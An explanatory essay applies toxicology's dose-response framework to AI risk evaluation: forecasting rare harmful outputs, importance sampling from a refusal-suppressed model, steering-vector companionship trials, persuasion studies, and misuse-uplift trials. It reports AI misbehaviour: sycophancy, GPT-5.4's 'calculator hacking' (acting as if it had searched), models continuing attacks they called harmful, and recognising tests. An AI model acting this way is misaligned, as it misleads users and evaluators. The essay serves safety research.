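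The main experiment covered 19 topics about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each topic, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries, used between 100 and 1,000 of them as the test, and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the top ten. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

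| Forecast | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

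The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk. Still, a developer relying on it would be falsely reassured by about one forecast in three.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead of attacks. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might give a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. But a model's answers don't necessarily predict its actions. AISI observed models continuing with an attack after calling it harmful.

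None of the deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than its test. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice as far on the logarithmic scale as anything they checked. Toxicologists have reason to be wary of such extrapolation, since the Red Book describes models that fitted the same animal data about equally well but diverged widely below the tested doses. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

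### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

The forecasts need elicitation probabilities, but directly measuring the probability of an output that appears once in 10,000 tries takes tens of thousands of samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one prewritten answer, but that probability excludes every other wording of the same harmful content.

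Angell and colleagues first measured how much a test misses when it samples only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any of the tricks people use to get around safety training, and gave them to five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They compared one answer per request, built by choosing the model's most likely next word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

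| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many answers sampled per request, the judge's own mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests that had produced only safe answers. Olmo's 17.9% limits how much of the table such mistakes could explain. Even if that figure were entirely due to error, the judge would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. If it errs equally often on the other models, most of their 64% to 99.5% is real.

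To measure small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They build an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations so that it refuses less often, and draw samples from that. Harmful answers are then common, and the researchers correct for having made them common. For a request c, they estimate the probability of harm as

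(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ)

where k is the number of samples, p(xᵢ | c) is the probability that the original model gives answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ | c) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 250 harmful answers. On average, each is 5,000 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the original, so each counts as 0.0002 of an answer. Together they count as 0.05 of an answer, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. By contrast, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

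The correction works only if the unsafe version can give every harmful answer that the original can. If the two models differ too much, a few samples with huge weights dominate the sum and make the estimate erratic. The researchers therefore blend the two models, or let the unsafe one write only the opening words, and choose the settings that keep the estimate most stable.

Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison covers only higher probabilities, because 10,000 brute-force samples cannot measure probabilities much below one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible number of samples could check directly. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not write out their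 reasoning first.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes another approach to reducing the sampling needed. It ranks prompts that have not yet failed by how likely they are to fail when sampled more times, based on their wording and their similarity to one another. Testers could then focus their sampling on the prompts most likely to have a hidden failure.

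### Extrapolating up instead of down

Toxicologists usually extrapolate down from high doses, while AI evaluators extrapolate up from thousands of test queries to the much larger number in deployment. An evaluator who sees no harmful outputs in testing still has to estimate how many will occur in use.

If queries are independent and their mix stays the same, the expected number of harmful outputs is exactly proportional to the number of queries. This gives the evaluator an advantage over a toxicologist, because a chemical might have a threshold dose below which it does no harm. Almost all the uncertainty is in the slope, the average probability of a harmful output per query, which depends heavily on queries too rare to appear in the test.

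Angell and colleagues' unsafe model is closer to a high-dose animal test, since it makes a rare effect common enough to study in a small sample. The researchers can correct for this increase much better than toxicologists can, because a language model assigns a probability to every answer. They can calculate how much more likely the unsafe version made each answer, while toxicologists have no such ratio for a tumor in a rat on the maximum dose.

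The analogy between query volume and dose is weakest in what the dose acts on. A dose of benzene acts inside one body, while a million queries from a million people have no combined effect on any one person. Query volume is more like the total dose across a population, or even the number of people exposed, so the same number measures both dose and exposure.

Repeated attempts by one attacker are different because a single success may be enough, so the number of attempts works as a dose in the ordinary sense. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts per query to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method, but their fit holds only for the kind of queries they tested.

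### Whether test queries resemble real ones

Queries are a less uniform unit of dose than micrograms of benzene, because two queries with the same meaning can carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In a sample of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their riskiest rewording.

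Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

OpenAI has tested the assumption on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. An automated grader measured how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared those rates with the rates after release. Over three releases, most predictions fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

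For GPT-5.4, the largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Without those differences, the change in queries between releases would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold.

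This is good evidence that past queries can stand in for future ones in ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence that simulation is worth the effort for every behavior. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor was about as accurate overall, although simulation was better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half. The study also leaves out situations where a change in the model changes the queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adjust their requests to what works, and that people find new uses for more capable models.

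Realistic queries also help because models can often recognize artificial ones as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. But even a large simulation with realistic queries can miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

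### From harmful outputs to harm

All these studies use a harmful output as their endpoint. Jones and colleagues usually look for a particular sentence or keyword, and the others rely on a judge or grader. None follows the output to the person who receives it. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the chapter on the four steps in the National Academies' Red Book, describes a similar gap in animal tests, where researchers know how much of a chemical they gave the animals but usually not how much reached the affected organ.

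The missing factor, the probability that a harmful output leads to an injury, can affect the estimate more than everything else in it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful outputs a day. If one in 10,000 leads to an injury, there is one injury every ten days, and if one in ten does, there are 100 a day. An output may repeat what the reader already knew, give instructions that contain the right keyword but would fail, or supply the one detail an attacker lacked. Better sampling makes the count of outputs more precise but cannot distinguish between these cases.

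A total also doesn't show how the queries are distributed among people. A thousand conversations with one user count the same as one conversation with each of a thousand users. That may be acceptable when the harm comes from a single dangerous answer, but when an effect builds up in one person over months, the total leaves out the most important information, which is how many queries each person made.

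## Dose as the intensity and duration of contact with people

Benzene affects a worker slowly, and attachment to a chatbot may likewise build up in one person over weeks. The comparison with benzene therefore fits attachment better than it fits the harmful outputs counted so far. The dose for such an effect consists of the intensity of each conversation, which is like the concentration of a vapor, and the duration of the contact. A count of queries doesn't separate the two.

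The simplest way to combine intensity and duration is to multiply them. Under Haber's rule, which toxicologists use for some inhaled poisons, the effect depends only on concentration multiplied by time (C × t), so half the concentration for twice as long does the same harm. The rule fails when the body can clear or repair the damage during exposure. For example, a bottle of whisky drunk over a month does much less harm than one drunk in an hour. In such cases, the dose rate, or the amount received per unit of time, matters as well as the total.

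### Setting the dose with a steering vector

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied both the intensity and the duration of contact in trials with about 3,500 British adults. The researchers, from Oxford and AISI, wanted to control how strongly a model seeks a relationship with its user, through behavior such as joking, claiming feelings and life experiences, confiding in the user and showing an interest in the friendship. They could have instructed the model how warm to be, but users can override such instructions by asking for a different style.

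They used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ sets the dose of a vector, v, that the researchers add to Llama-3.1-70B, a model with public weights. At λ = 1 they add one full copy of v, and the model becomes very warm. At λ = −1 they subtract a copy, which makes it cold and formal, and at 0 they leave it unchanged. To find v, they assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a distant one, and adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the distant ones more probable.

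An automated grader scored the results from 1 to 10. Each unit of λ raised the score by 2.39 points, compared with 1.83 for equivalent written instructions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for those to GPT-4o. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, models steered at λ = ±1.5 shifted by less than 0.25 points, while models given written instructions shifted by about 4.

A calibration study then checked that people noticed the dose by having 297 participants rate conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Their ratings rose linearly with λ, but the text's coherence showed no such trend. The researchers kept doses between −1 and 1 because stronger ones did more damage to the model's other abilities.

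Increasing the dose also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5 on the researchers' tests. Some of the effects of "relationship-seeking" may therefore be effects of sycophancy. The distinction matters little for predicting what warm, flattering models do to people, but it matters to a developer who hopes to keep the warmth and remove the flattery.

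### Twenty sessions and one

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, they gave 1,506 other people a single session and a follow-up survey about a month later.

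The main comparison in the four-week trial is between the two positive doses and the two negative ones. Most outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100, but the health scores are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores typically differ.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
| --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
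| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

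The averages don't show that the effects moved in opposite directions over time. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew in every group, and faster with warmer models, while the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction.

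The researchers also looked at individual participants and found that liking fell while sadness at parting rose in 23% of them. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. For warm models and personal topics compared with cold models and politics, it was one more person in every 11. But the researchers classified people by the direction of the two trends, so even a slight rise in sadness could count. Much of the rise also came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. A population estimate based on these ratios would count people with an early sign of dependence, which is well short of a diagnosis.

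One measure recorded what participants did instead of what they said they felt. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so staying took time but earned them nothing extra. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of single-session participants did so.

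The goodbyes are also the best evidence that repetition matters. A warmer model changed how many people said goodbye only in the four-week trial, and people in both trials made that choice at the end of a session with the AI. The evidence on future companionship is weaker. A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on people's intentions a month later, but the four-week group answered the same question on its last day of use. The difference in results could reflect how recently people had talked to the AI rather than how often. People were also not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are less secure than comparisons between doses.

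### The peak at moderate warmth

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting companionship in future were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at the warmer setting of λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that claims of lived experience and heavy displays of emotion put people off, much as a nearly human robot can. Belief that AI really is conscious, however, rose linearly with the dose.

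Because the curve is non-monotonic, a trial of only the strongest dose would have underestimated the effect of a milder one. The location of the peak is approximate because the researchers fitted a smooth curve through five tested doses. They tested nothing between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true maximum could be some way to either side of 0.5.

To place real products on the scale, the researchers collected replies to 100 prompts from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. A grader scored these along with replies from the steered Llama at known doses. The median 2025 model scored like Llama at λ = 0.28 (margin of error 0.22 to 0.39). This put the typical model on the rising part of the curve, where a little more warmth would be expected to increase attachment.

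Scores had been climbing by 0.95 points a year. If one unit of λ corresponds to 2.39 points, that is about 0.4 units a year, and the typical model would have risen from 0.28 to 0.5 in roughly seven months. This projection is rough because different automated graders produced the two figures and the trend may not have continued. Placing commercial models on the λ scale also assumes that people react to them as they do to a steered Llama with the same score, which the trials did not test.

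Training may push models toward the dose of warmth that produces the most attachment, even if developers only want to please users. Developers commonly train on people's preferences in single conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth appeals to people most in the first conversation, and that appeal and attachment peak at about the same dose.

### What four weeks did to people's health

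The trial found little evidence that this attachment harmed or improved people's mental health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a warm model ran from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so any average effect was probably very small.

An average can miss serious harm to a few people. If one user in 200 declined severely, by 2 SD, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD. The participants were also a sample of the general population, and the researchers point to lawsuits over the deaths of young users as a reason to think vulnerable people may respond differently.

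After a month of conversations, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was better off and the personal group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues therefore think it more likely that the personal group missed a benefit than that it was directly harmed, though this again depends on comparing two separate trials.

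The duration was modest too. Twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, which someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day would exceed within four days. In the year before the trial, 33% of participants had turned to AI at least once for company, social contact or emotional support. Of the whole sample, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship. Participants in the trial therefore talked to the chatbot as often as the most frequent users did before it, but possibly for less time.

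### Covert argument and open debate

One intense conversation changed political opinions much more than weeks of mild contact did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a two-option policy question, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points.

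These results do not establish that only intensity matters, because the experiment does not compare the same total dose at two rates. The covert chatbot was available for eight weeks, but the dose is how much argument people read, and someone who never brought up the policy read none. The covert group may have received less argument in two months than the open group did in one sitting.

The groups differed in other ways. People in the open conversation were concentrating on one subject and could tell that the AI was trying to change their minds. Some may also have guessed which answer the researchers were looking for. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.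 If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 or 9 would be left after a month, still far more than 1, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The form of the argument may explain some of it. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed written message, and a remark slipped into an answer about something else may work more like a written message than a conversation. Speed may matter as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg's team attributed AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to its delivering more information faster, which is a higher dose rate. A direct test would give two groups the same arguments, one group in a single sitting and the other over eight weeks, tell both the same thing about the AI's purpose, and measure opinion after the same delay.

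The covert effect may even be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 SD between any two. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce that noise, but an effect of 0.034 SD would still be hard to detect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate. Their argument is mainly about exposure. One open conversation has a large effect on the people who have it, but there may be few such people.

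### Hours of use and loneliness

In these trials, the researchers decided what kind of model people used, but ordinary users choose how long they talk, so their hours of use are hard to interpret as a dose.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, collected both experimental and observational evidence in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. In their four-week trial, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, among other conditions. In the October 2025 revision of the paper, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. They also report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

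Only the first result comes from randomization, and because every group used a chatbot, it doesn't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. The second is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier by taking time from friends. Lonely people may also use chatbots more because they want company, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. Or something else, such as losing a job, may leave a person with both more free time and more distress. Reverse causation is rarely a problem in studies of benzene, because developing leukemia doesn't lead people to inhale more of it.

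Statistical adjustment can bring self-selection back into a randomized trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users when usage time was held constant. But people chose how long to use the chatbot after learning which version they had. Suppose an engaging voice tempts cheerful people to talk for an hour, while only lonely people type for an hour. Among hour-long users, voice would then look protective even if it had no effect on loneliness.

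### Designs that can tell cause from result

Measuring loneliness before people start using a chatbot helps a little, because researchers can then compare heavy and light users who began equally lonely. But someone whose life is getting worse may both use the chatbot more and become lonelier, and researchers cannot detect that from a starting score.

Randomly assigning people to a chatbot or to something else gives much stronger evidence, because loneliness cannot influence who gets the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared people assigned a companion chatbot with a control group and found no significant overall effect on social health or loneliness. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), researchers assigned 300 first-semester students to text a fellow student, message a chatbot or write a one-sentence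 journal entry every day for two weeks. They had designed the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in the group texting a fellow student and by about 2% in each of the other two. Without the journal group, the 2% drop might have been mistaken for a benefit of the chatbot.

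These trials make it less likely that a few weeks of moderate use causes much loneliness in the average person. They don't provide a dose-response curve for hours, which would require assigning people to, say, 10, 30 or 90 minutes a day. Many participants would ignore such an assignment. Researchers can work around this by randomly encouraging some people to use a chatbot more and then calculating

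effect per extra hour = (difference in average loneliness) / (difference in average hours)

where both differences are between everyone who received the encouragement and everyone who did not. If the encouraged group averages half an hour more a day and scores 1 point lonelier, the estimate is 2 points per daily hour. The method assumes that the encouragement affects loneliness only through use of the chatbot. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study from Microsoft, has a similar layout, with 89 people encouraged to use AI for social and emotional conversations and 60 who carried on as usual. Attachment rose significantly in the encouraged group. Such a comparison supports a causal claim only if chance decides who gets the encouragement.

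Researchers could hardly justify assigning lonely people to hours of chatbot conversation every day. They could instead recruit people who already use chatbots that much and ask a randomly chosen half to cut back. If loneliness then fell in that half, heavy use would be part of the cause. If loneliness did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because friendships lost over a year of heavy use may not return within a few weeks.

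## Dose as the capability and help available to an attacker

When a person grows attached to a chatbot, any harm falls on that user, but in misuse an attacker uses the model to harm other people. The dose is then the help the attacker gets from the model, which depends on what the model can do and how well the attacker can use it. The response is the attacker's success.

Some attackers would succeed without AI. Assessors therefore need to know the uplift, the difference in success between people who have an AI system's help and comparable people who do not:

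uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

Researchers often report the ratio of the first probability to the second instead. The two measures can give very different impressions, depending on how often the comparison group succeeds. Three invented cases show this.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
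| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 | 20 |
| 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 | 400 |
| 20% | 22% | 2 points | 1.1 | 20 |

Tripling the success rate adds 20 successes in the first case and 400 in the second. To estimate harm, an assessor needs either the difference, or both the ratio and the comparison group's rate.

Uplift can also be negative, because a model may give bad advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

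### An uplift trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the skills needed to build a virus.

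A statistician from outside the team randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, so only chance or access to AI should explain a difference between the groups. The comparison group had search engines, textbooks and videos because a real attacker without AI would have them. Otherwise, the measured effect of AI would include help that a search engine already gives. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

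The researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the endpoint in advance. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI considerably reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them.

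The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. At the rate they observed, they had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore concludes only that a large effect was unlikely.

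The study found some signs of a smaller effect. The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. But they chose the combined analysis after seeing the results, and the 22 steps are not independent, since a participant who starts a task well is likely to complete several of them.

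Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. The evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were stuck may have asked for more help. The trial also had only one AI group and one comparison group, so it gives two points on the dose-response curve, one of them at zero dose. Randomly assigning people to models of different strengths would be a better test.

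### Trials on a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems from eight benchmarks to 10 people without a science background and 47 with scientific and programming experience. The first group alternated between working with and without AI, while each person in the second group worked only with it or only without it. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

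Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, p/(1 − p), rather than the probabilities. The accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4. The gap between the two measures grows as success becomes more common. In the invented case where success rises from 20% to 60%, the probability triples, but the odds ratio is 6.

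Participants in both studies used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A model can supply the whole answer to a written question, but a beginner in a laboratory still has to carry out the model's advice. Zhang's sample is narrower than the number of answers suggests, because the same ten people worked on six of the eight benchmarks.

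In Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet and another used an unreleased Amazon model. A third group wrote a plan using the internet and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

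The researchers decided in advance what would count as "material" uplift. The model had to raise scores on one or more measures by at least 10% of the scale, and the rise had to be statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test; the biological plans, from about 140 participants, did not. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

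No group revised its plans without the model, so the improvement in the revised plans on the second day includes whatever people would have gained from more time. This makes the model look more helpful than it was. But requiring both comparisons to be significant, after a strict correction for testing many measures, makes real uplift easier to miss. Nobody carried out the plans, so the endpoint is the experts' opinion of whether they would work.

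### Asking experts to draw the curve

Experts can estimate a whole curve without a trial. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this for a criminal group attacking a large company. They asked only about the step of creating and deploying malware once the group is inside the company's systems. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

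For the dose, the researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took on each one. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that were the hardest puzzle their AI model could solve. The experts, in two groups, wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their group and revised it. Averaging the revised estimates for the first three puzzles gives:

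| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human time) | Chance of success, Group A | Chance of success, Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |

Members of Group A gave estimates of 55% to 60% for the fourth puzzle, at 244 minutes. Overall, Murray and colleagues report a 30–35% chance of success with early 2025 models and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

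The groups disagreed about what a puzzle measures. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles leave out. More puzzles would not settle this, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, but a trial with people might.

The curve is also based on very few people, since only five experts gave usable estimates for all five puzzles. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Human solving time is also an imperfect unit of dose. Group A's average fell slightly from the second puzzle to the third, and one member explained that the third was more tedious but needed less creativity.

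To use the curve, an assessor has to place a real model on it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one way to do this, starting from the model's overall Cybench score. The example model solved 20 of the 42 puzzles, and results for five others were missing. Counting those five as failures gives a score of 48%. The assessor then assumes that the model can solve the easiest 48% of the puzzles and looks up the hardest of these on the curve. The paper calls its treatment of the missing puzzles conservative, but counting them as failures lowers the estimated risk, whereas a toxicologist's conservative assumption would normally raise it.

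### Measuring the cost of an attack

An important effect of AI on skilled attackers may not show up in their success rates. A group that already succeeds nine times in ten can raise its success rate by at most 10 percentage points. But if AI cuts the cost of each attack by four-fifths, the group can attack five times as often on the same budget. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how much AI reduces the money, time, effort and expertise an attack requires.

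*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on bottlenecks, the steps that are hardest for attackers, and describes them as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 for one step and $5,000 for another. Halving the cost of the expensive step saves $30,000, while making the cheap one free saves only $5,000.

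The Google DeepMind team analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven common types of attack. They used incident records and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, then chose 50 hacking challenges that test the skills involved. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of them, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

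Their results don't amount to a cost estimate. The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, but a 40% success rate doesn't mean attacks cost 40% less. A failed attempt might cost the attacker almost nothing, or it might alert the victim. The researchers show the possible savings in a shaded chart without amounts. Even if we knew the exact saving, we wouldn't know how many more attacks people would launch when attacks become cheaper. In their own method, Murray, Barrett and their co-authors put more weight on the likelihood of success, because they think that measure may suit more kinds of risk.

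### Results that go out of date

Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, according to an essay by one of the trial's researchers, published by METR (2026). Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial. They can run benchmarks in that time, but models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer cite low scores as evidence of safety.

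The essay proposes running trials about every six months to establish what benchmark scores mean for real users, and relying on benchmarks in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the costs the essay gives for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), and skilled staff were harder to find than money. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a worrying result, which a developer cannot do once it has let people download a model's weights.

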